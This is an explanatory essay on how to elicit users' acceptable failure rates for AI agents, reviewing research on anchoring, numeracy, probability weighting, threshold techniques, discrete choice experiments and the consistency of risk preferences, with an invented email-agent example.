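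Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran three further experiments and found the effect in each. It persisted when students drew the numbers at random from a deck of cards, and when they first recalled what they had paid for similar products. Combining their data with earlier studies, Yoon and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.27 between the starting number and the amount people would pay. An extra dollar in the starting price raised that amount by about 23 cents. They left out field experiments in which shoppers made real payments, where others had found weak effects or none. They could not explain why Fudenberg and colleagues had found no effect, although the effect was weaker when the starting numbers covered only a narrow part of the range of prices people considered reasonable.

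None of these experiments asked about failure rates, so nobody knows how far a starting number would move a reliability target. Researchers can easily reduce the risk by leaving out examples such as "for instance, 5%" and asking for the limit before mentioning the current failure rate or the rate for humans. But people also need to know how often existing systems fail. One solution is to ask twice, before and after giving that information, and report both answers.

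Some methods need a starting number, including the threshold tasks that medical researchers use to find acceptable risks. Randomising the number shows how much it affects answers, but doesn't remove the effect from the average, because the researcher still chooses the range. Starting numbers of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% will pull answers towards 6%. Starting numbers of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% give small failure rates much more prominence, although both sets go up to 10%.

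### Percentages, fractions and pictures

Many people find it hard to convert small risks from one format to another. Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (1997) asked American women to express 1 in 1,000 as a percentage, and only about one in five could. If a survey asks for an acceptable failure rate as a percentage, someone who means 0.1% may therefore answer 1%, which permits ten times as many failures.

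People misjudge fractions because they pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the total. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high. But a smaller total can also make a risk look bigger. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that people thought a chance of 1 in 200 was greater than a chance of 5 in 1,000, although the two are equal. Perhaps "1 in 200" makes it easier to imagine being the one person affected.

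A more basic drawback of the "1 in X" format for comparing systems is that a larger X means a smaller risk. Someone choosing between 1 in 250 and 1 in 400 has to remember that the second is safer, and can't easily see by how much. With a common denominator, the two become 40 and 25 in 10,000. The denominator should stay the same throughout the survey.

Format most affects the answers of people with low numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Peters and colleagues (2006) asked participants how dangerous a psychiatric patient was, after telling them either that 10% of similar patients would commit an act of violence or that 10 out of every 100 would. Less numerate participants thought the patient more dangerous when they read "10 out of every 100", while the format made little difference to more numerate ones. In another task, less numerate participants were also more influenced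 by whether an exam result was given as the share of answers right or the share wrong. Averaging everyone's answers may therefore mix stable judgements from some people with judgements from others that depend on the format.

Icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with one for each case and the failures in a different colour, can help. Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) found that they helped people, especially the less numerate, judge how much a treatment reduced a risk. A grid of 1,000 squares with 10 in red shows both the failures and the successes, which also avoids having to choose between positive and negative wording. But such grids don't work for very rare failures, because showing one failure in 100,000 would take 100 of them, 99 with no red squares.

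Researchers can easily check whether respondents understand their answers by showing them what the answers mean. If someone enters 1%, the survey can show that this allows 10 failures in 1,000 jobs, or about one a month for a person who uses the agent 100 times a month. The respondent can then confirm or change the answer.

### Small probabilities that count for more

A person can understand a 1% risk perfectly and still give it more influence on a choice than a 1% share of the possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) described this tendency, called probability weighting, with the function

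w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

where p is the actual probability, w(p) is the weight it gets in the choice, and g controls the strength of the distortion. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated g at 0.69 for losses. For a probability of 1%, p^g is then 0.0417, the bracket is 1.035, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.051. The weight is 0.0417/1.051, or about 4%.

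| Actual probability of a loss | Weight with g = 0.69 | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |

Overweighting small probabilities can make a user's target stricter. Suppose an agent saves its user 20 minutes on every job but occasionally makes a mistake that wastes 500 minutes. Suppose also that value is linear, so losing 500 minutes is exactly 25 times as bad as saving 20 is good. The sure benefit is then worth 4% of the possible loss, so a user who weighs probabilities at face value will accept a failure rate of up to 4%. The break-even formula gives the same result, because a failure leaves the user 480 minutes worse off overall, and 20/(20 + 480) is 4%. A user with the weights in the table will accept a failure rate of only about 1%, because the weight has already reached 4%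 at that probability.

The second user refuses an agent that would, on average, save her time. At a failure rate of 2%, 100 jobs save 2,000 minutes and lose 1,000, a net saving of more than 16 hours.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated that people also weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. With this weighting added, the acceptable failure rate in the example falls further, to about 0.3%, less than a tenth of the break-even rate.

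The function may also help explain why people ask for no failures at all. Reducing a risk from 11% to 10% lowers its weight by about 1 point, while reducing it from 1% to zero lowers it by 4. Both changes prevent one failure in 100 jobs, but someone who weighs risks this way would value the second about four times as much.

These figures are only a rough guide to any real group of users. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles for money. The smallest probability in those gambles was 1%, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. The weights also depend heavily on g. A 0.1% risk gets a weight of about 0.4% if g is 0.8, but about 1.4% if g is 0.61, the students' figure for gains. Individuals differ too, and some may not overweight small risks at all.

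### Whether to correct the weighting

If users of the agent say they would accept a 1% failure rate, but the weighting function implies that 4% would suit their stated gains and losses, someone has to choose which number to use as the target.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the 1%. The people who set it will live with the failures, and counting minutes saved leaves out their worry about mistakes. They may also doubt the stated failure rate, which would make an extra margin sensible. Correcting their answer would replace it with one they did not give, based on an estimate from other people's gambles.

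The best argument for correction is that weighted answers depend on the unit of use, such as a single use or a whole year. Suppose someone uses a system 100 times a year, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a large loss. If she considers each use separately, she gives each risk a weight of 0.17%, so she will want benefits over the year worth about 17% of that loss. If she considers the year as a whole, she gives the risk of about 1% a weight of 4%, and will be satisfied with benefits worth 4% of the loss. The system and her use of it are the same in both cases, so it is hard to defend both answers as her true preference, and a target based on either would reflect the survey designer's choice of unit.

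Economists have looked for a neutral way to decide when a choice is a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods: looking for specific misunderstandings, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task where that behaviour is clearly wrong. In experiments on risky choice, the methods identified different choices as improvable and led to different conclusions about which attitudes to risk were legitimate. A researcher who corrects a stated reliability target therefore has to justify both the method and the size of the correction.

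The answer probably depends on who the target is for. A person deciding how far to trust an agent with her own time can reasonably keep her 1%, once she has seen that 4% is the break-even point. A company that runs the agent on a million jobs a year at a 1% failure rate will have about 10,000 failures, give or take a few hundred if they are independent, so it faces almost no uncertainty about the total. It should compare the harm from those failures with the benefit of the other 990,000 jobs, and treat any additional weight on failure as a separate judgement about fairness or severity.

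In either case, asking again is better than applying the function backwards. A researcher can show the 1% respondent the minutes saved and lost over 1,000 jobs at 1%, 2% and 4%, and ask whether she wants to change her answer. If she keeps it, she has a reason that the averages leave out, and the researcher can ask what it is.

### Risks people learn from use

People who learn about a rare risk from experience often make the opposite mistake and give it too little weight. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read this description, 36% took the gamble. Others saw no probabilities. They pressed buttons to see sample outcomes from each option, as many times as they liked, and then made one choice that counted. Of this group, 72% took the gamble.

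Much of the difference comes from small samples. People typically drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each option. An event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws, so many people never saw the large loss. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined many such experiments and confirmed the gap, which was larger when one option had a certain outcome.

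Daily users of an AI agent learn in much the same way. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 jobs, and each user gives it 20 jobs a week. After three months, or 260 jobs, about 77% of users will have seen no failures. The rest will have seen a failure rate of at least 1 in 260, nearly four times the true rate. If asked whether the agent is reliable enough to work without supervision, most of the first group will probably say yes and many of the second will say no, though neither group knows much about how often it fails.

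An accurate estimate of the failure rate doesn't necessarily make people careful. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy, judging only from experience, gave the closest average estimate of its error rate: 22%, when the true rate was 17%. Yet they also followed its wrong advice most often. They followed it more as the assisted trials went on, while the students who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong stayed cautious throughout.

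Two users who have seen the same number of failures can also form different views of the failure rate, depending on how hard the failed tasks were. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it made a mistake on an easy task than after a mistake on a hard one. This is reasonable if a mistake on an easy task suggests that the system makes many others.

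*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a model's stated accuracy still influences people's trust after they have used it, alongside the accuracy they observe. A company that wants a reliability target from its users can therefore show them the combined record of all users, which is better than an advertised figure or their own few weeks of experience. If 500 people have each given the agent 260 jobs, that record covers 130,000 jobs and about 130 failures. The company can give the number of failures, describe a few chosen at random, and then ask how many failures in the next 130,000 jobs would make people want to go back to checking the agent's work.

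## Working back to the target from choices

Medical researchers often need to know how much risk patients would accept from a treatment, but they rarely ask for the number outright. They usually ask patients to choose between treatments, changing the risks from one question to the next, and work out the limit from the choices. Regulators use the results. *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration used evidence from one such study when it widened the approved use of home dialysis.

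The same methods could produce a reliability target for an AI system. Each choice includes the benefit and the alternative, which most of the direct questions about AI left out. People can also say which of two options they would take without having a failure rate in mind.

### The threshold technique

The threshold technique starts with two options. One is a fixed alternative, usually whatever people have now, and the other offers a larger benefit at some added risk. The researcher varies only one risk of the second option, raising it if the person accepts that option and lowering it if she refuses. The questions continue until she switches, and her maximum acceptable risk lies between the highest level she accepted and the lowest she refused.

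*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* (Simons, Janssen and colleagues, 2022) used the technique with 289 close relatives of people with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammatory disease. Participants imagined that they had joint pain and that tests showed they had a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. They could do nothing or take a preventive treatment for a year, which would reduce the chance to 20% but had three risks.

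| Risk | Starting level | Steps down | Steps up | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 5% | 4%, 2% | 7%, 10% | 29.1% |
| Serious infection | 2% | 1.5%, 1% | 3%, 5% | 9.1% |
| Serious, possibly irreversible side effect | 0.02% | 0.01%, 0.001% | 0.05%, 0.1% | 0.85% |

The survey varied one risk at a time and held the other two at their starting levels. Someone who accepted a 5% and then a 7% chance of mild side effects, but refused 10%, had a limit between 7% and 10%. Researchers can treat the midpoint, 8.5%, as the limit, or use interval regression, which estimates the group's average limit directly from everyone's intervals.

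Each of the three average limits is higher than the highest risk offered in the choices. Many participants must have accepted every level they saw, so their choices show only that their limits were above 10%, 5% or 0.1%. The averages therefore depend on how researchers handle these open-ended answers. In a related survey of the British public, *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) asked such people directly for the highest risk they would accept, which is the question the technique is supposed to avoid.

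The estimates for rare harms are particularly fragile. When Simons and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, education and beliefs, the estimated average limit for serious side effects was −0.28%. A negative limit is impossible, although the margin of error included small positive values.

Participants accepted lower risks of more serious harms, as expected, but the size of their limits is harder to believe. At the average limit for mild side effects, treating 100 people would prevent 40 cases of arthritis and cause 29 cases of mild side effects and two serious infections. If the benefit and harms exactly balance at that limit, a mild side effect is about 1.1 times as bad as developing arthritis, assuming that harm rises in proportion to risk. Yet the same participants expected arthritis to affect their lives severely, rating its effect 8.3 out of 10 on average. The low starting level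 of 5% may have pulled their limits down.

The limits people state can also vary too little with the size of the benefit. Hauber and Coulter describe a study by Devereaux and colleagues of drugs that prevent strokes but can cause severe bleeding. To lower their risk of stroke by 8 percentage points, patients would accept an average increase of 17.4 points in their risk of bleeding. To lower it by only 3 points, they would still accept 14.7. The first benefit was nearly three times the second, but the limit was only 18% higher. This may be partly because the larger reduction came from warfarin, which needs regular monitoring, and the smaller one from aspirin. Another possible reason is that both series of questions started at a 25% risk of bleeding.

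Evidence on whether starting levels affect people's choices is mixed. Several studies reviewed by Hauber and Coulter varied the starting levels and found no statistically significant effect. An experiment by Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas did find one, in a choice between an order not to resuscitate and a resuscitation that could leave the patient either healthy or brain-dead. Resuscitation was at first certain to leave the patient healthy for one group of participants and brain-dead for the other, and the researchers then worsened the odds for the first group and gradually improved them for the second. The first group required better odds of healthy survival to choose resuscitation than the second did. If people react to AI systems in the same way, a survey that starts with a perfect agent and adds errors will produce a stricter target than one that starts with a bad agent and removes them.

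### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, several features of the options vary at once. Veldwijk and colleagues gave 982 members of the British public 15 choices each, between two hypothetical treatments and no treatment. The treatments differed in how far they reduced the chance of arthritis, how and how often people took them, and how likely they were to cause each of the three harms in the relatives' survey. The researchers used all the choices together to estimate how much weight people gave each feature, because no single choice shows anyone's limit.

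The estimates rest on random utility theory. Utility here means how attractive an option is to someone, and the theory assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility. As *Preventing rheumatoid arthritis*, an earlier choice experiment, explains, researchers can't measure everything that makes an option attractive, so they treat part of its utility as random and predict only the probability of each choice. In the most common model, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

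P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)),

where V_A and V_B are the parts of utility that the listed features explain. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If A is ahead by one unit it is 73%, and if A is ahead by two units it is 88%. Software then finds the weights that best fit the choices people made.

Once the weights are known, the limit is a ratio:

maximum acceptable risk = −(utility of the benefit) / (utility of one unit of risk).

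In the British survey, each percentage-point reduction in the chance of arthritis was worth 0.05 units of utility, so a 40-point reduction was worth 2.0. Each percentage point of serious infection risk was worth −0.14. Dividing 2.0 by 0.14 gives a limit of about 14.3%, close to the 14.0% that Veldwijk and colleagues report.

However, the survey included no infection risk above 5%, so the 14% limit is an extrapolation. It assumes that the tenth percentage point bothers people as much as the second. The problem is worse for mild side effects. A risk of 2% had a utility of 0.10, 5% had 0.06 and 10% had −0.15. Going from the lowest risk to the highest lowered utility by only 0.25, an eighth of the benefit. The researchers extended the line between the two highest levels to find the risk that would cancel the rest of the benefit, and arrived at 50.8%, about five times the highest risk in the survey.

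The limit depends on which line is used. With the rounded weights above, the slope between 5% and 10% gives a limit of about 48%, while the average slope between 2% and 10% gives 64%. People might also refuse any treatment with a 30% chance of side effects, or hardly care about the difference between 30% and 50%. The choices support the more modest conclusion that people would accept a rise in mild side effects from 2% to 10% in return for a chance of arthritis about 5 percentage points lower. Researchers who need the limit for a larger benefit have to include larger risks in the survey.

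### The standard gamble

The standard gamble is a related method for measuring how bad a state of health is. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* describes it as a choice between living with a condition for life and a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. The researcher varies the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good. If full health has a value of 1 and death a value of 0, someone who is indifferent at a chance of death p gives the condition a value of 1 − p. This follows the break-even formula again, since winning the gamble would raise the value by b = p and losing would lower it by h = 1 − p, so b/(b + h) = p.

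The calculation assumes that people take probabilities at face value. Suppose a condition is worth 0.96 to someone, so that she should accept up to a 4% chance of death to cure it. If she overweights small probabilities and treats a 1% chance as if it were 4%, she will accept a risk of only 1%. The researcher will then record a value of 0.99 and conclude that the condition is only a quarter as bad as it is.

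Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured such distortions for three health states. The standard gamble and the time trade-off, in which people give up years of life for better health, produced significantly different values. The differences disappeared once the researchers corrected for probability weighting, loss aversion and the way people value additional years of life.

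Probability weighting also affects the threshold technique, but the result there is simply the highest risk a person would accept. Someone who refuses any risk above 1% has still told the researcher what she would choose. In the standard gamble, her refusal is used to calculate how bad she considers the condition, and the error from probability weighting carries over into any later calculation that uses that value.

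### Several risks at once

Failures that differ greatly in severity need separate limits, but it would be a mistake to find each limit separately and then approve any system that meets them all. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022) explain in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* that each limit is the level at which one risk cancels out the whole benefit while all other risks stay the same. A treatment that reaches the limits for two risks therefore needs twice the benefit to break even.

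In the arthritis survey, if harm rises in proportion to risk, a treatment at all three average limits would do about 2.3 times as much harm as its benefit could offset. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of arthritis by about 93 percentage points, but that chance was only 60% to begin with.

SMART counts the benefit once and finds every combination of risks that exactly uses it up. For two risks, r₁ and r₂, the condition is

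utility of the benefit = D₁(r₁) + D₂(r₂),

where D₁ and D₂ are the amounts of utility that people lose to each risk. If both losses rise in proportion to the risk, this simplifies to

r₁/M₁ + r₂/M₂ = 1,

where M₁ and M₂ are the separate limits. A treatment that uses 30% of one limit can use up to 70% of the other.

This shortcut fails when losses don't rise in proportion to risk. Fairchild and colleagues give three invented sets of weights for two equally bad risks. In all three, a 15% risk carries a loss of 7.5 units, but the sets differ in how the loss rises between zero and 15%. For a benefit worth 5 units, they give the following limits.

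| Effect of each additional percentage point | Limit for one risk alone | Limit for each when both are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 10% | 5% |
| Smaller as the risk grows | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Larger as the risk grows | 11.9% | 8% |

If most of the harm comes from having any risk at all, adding a second risk lowers the limit on each by more than half. If small risks hardly bother people, they can accept two moderate risks more easily than one large one.

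Fairchild and colleagues also applied the method to the choices 419 people made about heart failure devices, which could improve physical functioning but raised the risks of death and severe bleeding within 30 days. For an improvement from the third to the second of four symptom classes, people would accept up to 2.0 additional percentage points of death risk or 3.7 of bleeding risk if only one of the two rose. According to the published weights, if a device added one point of death risk, they would still accept about 3.1 points of bleeding risk. The straight-line shortcut gives only 1.9, because it overstates how much the first additional point of death risk bothered people.

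*Implementing simultaneous maximum acceptable risk thresholds*, a later study of 177 British patients and 246 from four other European countries, found that tolerance for each of three risks was always lower in combination than alone. Calculating combined limits requires estimating how people's losses grow with each risk, which a choice experiment makes possible. A standard threshold survey varies one risk at a time and gives only the end points of each loss curve, so researchers who want to combine its limits have to assume the curve's shape between them.

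### An invented example: the email agent

Suppose an agent answers routine email and saves its user two hours a week. It sends 50 messages a week, and occasionally one goes to the wrong person, so a client reads something meant for a colleague. The risk is the chance that this happens in a given week. The people and numbers in this example are invented.

A researcher first uses the threshold technique with one user, Anna. In the fixed alternative, she writes all her own email, loses the two hours and sends nothing to the wrong person.

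| Chance of a wrong message in a week | Anna's choice |
|---|---|
| 5% | Agent |
| 10% | Agent |
| 20% | Her own email |
| 15% | Her own email |

Anna's limit is between 10% and 15%. The midpoint, 12.5%, is one wrong message every eight weeks. The agent saves her 16 hours in that time, so she is treating a wrong message as roughly as bad as losing 16 hours of work. The researcher can tell her this and ask whether it sounds right.

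The researcher then runs a choice experiment with 300 users. Each makes 12 choices between two agents and writing their own email. The agents save one, two or four hours a week and have a 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% chance of sending a wrong message. Writing one's own email has a utility of zero, and the estimated weights are

V = 0.6 × hours saved − 0.08 × risk in percentage points − 0.4.

The final −0.4 is the average user's reluctance to let any agent handle their email, however good it is. An agent that saves two hours with a 5% risk has a utility of 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.4. One that saves four hours with a 10% risk has a utility of 2.4 − 0.8 − 0.4, or 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that 69% of users would choose the four-hour agent over the two-hour one.

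Saving two hours adds 1.2 units of benefit and each percentage point of risk subtracts 0.08, so the ratio formula gives a limit of 1.2/0.08, or 15 percentage points. This is the additional risk that users would accept from one agent to save two hours more than with another. When the alternative is writing the email themselves, their reluctance to use an agent reduces the benefit by 0.4 units, to 0.8, and the limit is 0.8/0.08, or 10%. Both limits are within the range of risks that the users saw.

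The relevant figure for deciding whether people should use the agent at all is 10%, which is about one wrong message in 500 for someone who sends 50 messages a week. Anna's 12.5% doesn't contradict this, because she is one user and the 10% comes from the average weights of 300 users.

Now suppose that the agent can also overlook an urgent incoming message, and that the experiment puts the cost of this at 0.04 units for each percentage point of weekly risk. The limit for overlooked messages alone is 0.8/0.04, or 20%. An agent that reached both limits would have a utility of −0.8, and the model predicts that only 31% of users would choose it over writing their own email. The target should therefore be a joint one:

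w/10 + m/20 ≤ 1,

where w is the percentage chance of a wrong message in a week and m is the percentage chance of an overlooked one. If testing shows that w is 4, m can be at most 12.

### Choosing a method

The number of available respondents may determine which method researchers can use. van Overbeeke, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, compared nine methods for a study of Belgian haemophilia patients. They ruled out a choice experiment because they doubted they could recruit 100 people, and chose the threshold technique, which other researchers had used with about 20.

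| | Threshold technique | Discrete choice experiment | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | About 20 at the least, usually under 100 | Usually 100 to 300 | Can be under 100 |
| Burden | Often up to three choices per risk | Many choices between options with several features (15 in the British survey) | Repeated choices, usually involving a chance of death |
| Individual estimates | An interval for each person | Mainly group averages | A value for each person |
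| Characteristic errors | Pull of the starting level; limits above the highest level offered | Extrapolation; wrong assumptions about how harm grows with risk | Distortion from probability weighting and loss aversion |

*Different diseases, different needs* (Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues, 2024) reports a threshold survey about gene therapy, with 85 completed responses from people affected by three rare inherited diseases. People with Gaucher disease, which existing drugs treat well, were the most cautious and mostly preferred to keep their current treatment. Parents of children with a severe disease that has no approved treatment tended to accept more risk. This makes sense because the parents had a much worse alternative, but only eight of them took part.

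A choice experiment requires more of each person, but people don't seem to find it harder. In the British survey, which included both methods, 72% rated the choice experiment easy or very easy to understand, compared with 65% for the threshold questions. Veldwijk and colleagues point out that researchers have established guidelines for designing choice experiments but not threshold surveys, so better design may explain some of the difference.

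The threshold technique has a clearer advantage when researchers need to know individual people's limits. They can estimate these from a choice experiment, but 15 choices give little information about one person's weights. The two methods can agree on average and still disagree about individuals, as Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026) found for about half of their respondents in *Means Can Be Deceiving*.

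The threshold technique is the practical choice for an organisation with 30 administrators and one type of failure to worry about. The survey should randomise the starting level and continue well beyond the failure rate the organisation expects people to accept. A company with thousands of users and an agent that can fail in several ways should run a choice experiment, because it needs to know how much of one type of failure people would accept in exchange for less of another.

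## Checking whether a person's answers hold up

Anna's four choices about the email agent put her limit between a 10% and a 15% weekly chance of a wrong message. An organisation that sets up her agent using that limit assumes she would give much the same answer if asked in a different way or asked again next month. Agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing is called convergent validity. Two medical studies tested it for acceptable risk by giving the same people both a choice experiment and the threshold technique.

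### Two methods, the same people

Veldwijk and colleagues surveyed 982 British adults, who completed both tasks in random order. Each task measured how much added risk people would accept to lower their chance of rheumatoid arthritis by 40 percentage points.

| Risk | Highest level in the choices | Limit from the choice experiment (95% interval) | Limit from the threshold technique (95% interval) |
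|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 10% | 50.8% (34.7 to 66.8) | 18.1% (16.3 to 19.9) |
| Serious infection | 5% | 14.0% (10.9 to 17.1) | 10.2% (8.9 to 11.6) |
| Serious side effects | 0.1% | 1.2% (0.5 to 2.0) | 1.4% (0.8 to 2.0) |

Veldwijk and colleagues checked whether the intervals overlapped, and found that they did for the two serious risks but not for mild side effects. This is a lenient test, because the intervals for serious infection overlapped even though, based on the published standard errors, a gap of 3.8 points or more would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if both methods had the same underlying average. The overlap also disappeared when the researchers analysed the choices in either of two simpler ways.

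All six limits are higher than the highest risk in the choices. The choice experiment's figures are therefore extrapolations, and the threshold figures depend on limits that people named themselves, so the close match for serious side effects may be partly luck.

Extrapolation probably explains much of the gap for mild side effects, but Veldwijk and colleagues suggest two other reasons. In the choice experiment, people saw all three risks together, and mild side effects may have seemed unimportant beside a serious infection. People may also have given lower threshold answers because they anchored on the low starting level. If serious risks do make mild ones seem unimportant, people asked only about misfiled emails will set a stricter limit than people who are also thinking about deleted records.

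The methods also gave different results for who refuses all risk. In the threshold task, 27 people said they would accept no risk of any kind. In the choice experiment, 12 of them refused every treatment, far more than the one or two expected by chance. The other 15 chose a treatment at least once, even though every treatment carried at least a 2% chance of mild side effects.

The averages in the second study, by Sutphin and colleagues, are more encouraging. The researchers asked 249 people about devices for treating peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries, usually in the legs. Some devices made a repeat procedure less likely but raised the risk of dying within five years. The average limit people set on that risk was 13.0% in the choice experiment and 13.8% with the threshold technique.

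These figures are probably total risks, although Sutphin and colleagues describe them as increases above a baseline risk of 8%. A companion study by Reed, Sutphin and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying patients' preferences on tradeoffs between mortality risk and reduced need*, reported a total of 12.6%, or 4.6 percentage points above the baseline. Sutphin, Wallace and colleagues also reported that the threshold questions stopped at a total risk of 20%, in an earlier account of the comparison, *Comparing Maximum-Acceptable Risk Estimates from 2 Preference-Elicitation Methods*. If the figures are totals, people accepted an added risk of about 5 points by one method and 6 by the other.

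For 48.2% of people, the two limits differed by more than 2 percentage points, which is a lot when the average added risk is only 5 or 6. In the earlier account, the gaps averaged 2.5 points and reached as much as 12, the full width of the range from 8% to 20%.

The order of the tasks mattered too. The choice experiment gave an average limit of 14.3% among people who did it first and 13.0% across the whole sample, which implies about 12% among those who did it second. Answering the threshold questions first therefore seems to have made people stricter in the choice experiment. The threshold answers barely changed with the order. A researcher who uses both methods should randomise their order and check whether the group average stays the same when it includes only the task each person did first.

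### Why averages can agree when individuals don't

Suppose each answer equals the person's real limit plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between a person's two answers would then have a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, and 48% of people would give answers more than 2 points apart. Sutphin and colleagues found almost exactly this. The average of 249 such answers would have a standard error of 2/√249, or 0.13 points, because most of the errors cancel out.

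Other explanations would fit the same figures. For example, half the respondents might really be stricter in a choice experiment and half more lenient. In either case, the average is of some use to someone setting a public standard, but someone configuring an agent for one user has only that user's answers. If the user's real limit is a 5% failure rate and her answer has the same error, there is about a one in six chance that she will say 7% or more. Her agent could then fail at least 40% more often than she would accept.

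Errors don't always cancel out, even in a large group. Andersson, Holm and colleagues warn in *Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* that random mistakes bias the results of most methods for measuring attitudes to risk. Suppose careful respondents have an average limit of 1%, but a fifth of the sample answers at random on a scale from 0% to 20%. The random answers average 10%, so the overall average is 2.8%, nearly three times the careful respondents' limit. Adding more respondents would make this figure more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

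Two methods can also agree because they restrict people's answers to the same range. Limits spread evenly between 8% and 20% would average 14%, close to the threshold result in the artery study. The agreement would be more convincing if it held when one method used a much wider range.

### How consistent people are about risk in general

Psychologists and economists have compared many more measures of people's general willingness to take risks. These comparisons are less relevant to reliability targets than the medical ones, because none of the measures has people state an acceptable failure rate and many have them gamble for small sums. But they use far larger samples and show how people respond when researchers ask about risk in different ways.

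In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk preference. Some were self-ratings, such as how willing people are to take risks. Others were behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst. The rest asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the measures.

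*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. It estimated the reliability of each type of measure, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of its type (Frey) | Correlation after six months (Frey) | Average correlation with others of its type (Bagaïni) | Reliability (Bagaïni) |
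|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Different types of measure agreed even less. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and behavioural tasks, and the larger review found correlations of about 0.1 or less between types. Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) also found weak correlations between self-ratings and choices with real rewards among more than 13,000 people.

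People often switch between avoiding and seeking risk when their preferences are measured in different ways. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of people switched at least once. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) also compared six methods and, according to Holzmeister and Stefan's *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (2020), found substantial differences in the results even after allowing for measurement error and for how well people handle numbers.

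The tasks also predicted everyday behaviour poorly. In the study by Frey and colleagues, the risky activities people reported had an average correlation of 0.13 with self-ratings and 0.03 with behavioural tasks. The first correlation may be higher partly because the activities and the ratings were both self-reported.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) draws on earlier research of this kind and calls hypothetical choices a highly unreliable way to measure attitudes to risk. It emphasizes that different methods rank people's caution in different orders, so no simple adjustment can convert one method's results into another's. A developer who set agents' permissions using new users' scores on a short quiz about gambles would have little reason to expect the settings to suit those users.

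### How much measurement error explains

Some of the disagreement must come from error, because two noisy measures can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. With the six-month correlations as reliabilities, self-ratings and behavioural tasks could correlate at most √(0.68 × 0.46), or 0.56. The observed 0.06 therefore corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures in this way, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and self-ratings remained.

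Measurement error is a better explanation for low correlations between tasks when the tasks resemble each other. In the review by Bagaïni and colleagues, behavioural tasks had a reliability of 0.25 and correlated at 0.20, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 without measurement error. The same calculation with Frey and colleagues' figures gives only 0.17. Their tasks ranged from lotteries to card games and judging traffic, while those in the review were mostly about money. Both estimates are rough because they are calculated from averages. Bagaïni and colleagues tested the explanation more directly and found that the reliability of measures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed.

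Error could also explain some of the preference reversals that led Slovic to doubt that people have settled preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models people's choices and the prices they set as measurements with different amounts of noise, and points out that there is no reason to expect the same noise in both. So a reversal alone doesn't prove that a person lacks a settled preference.

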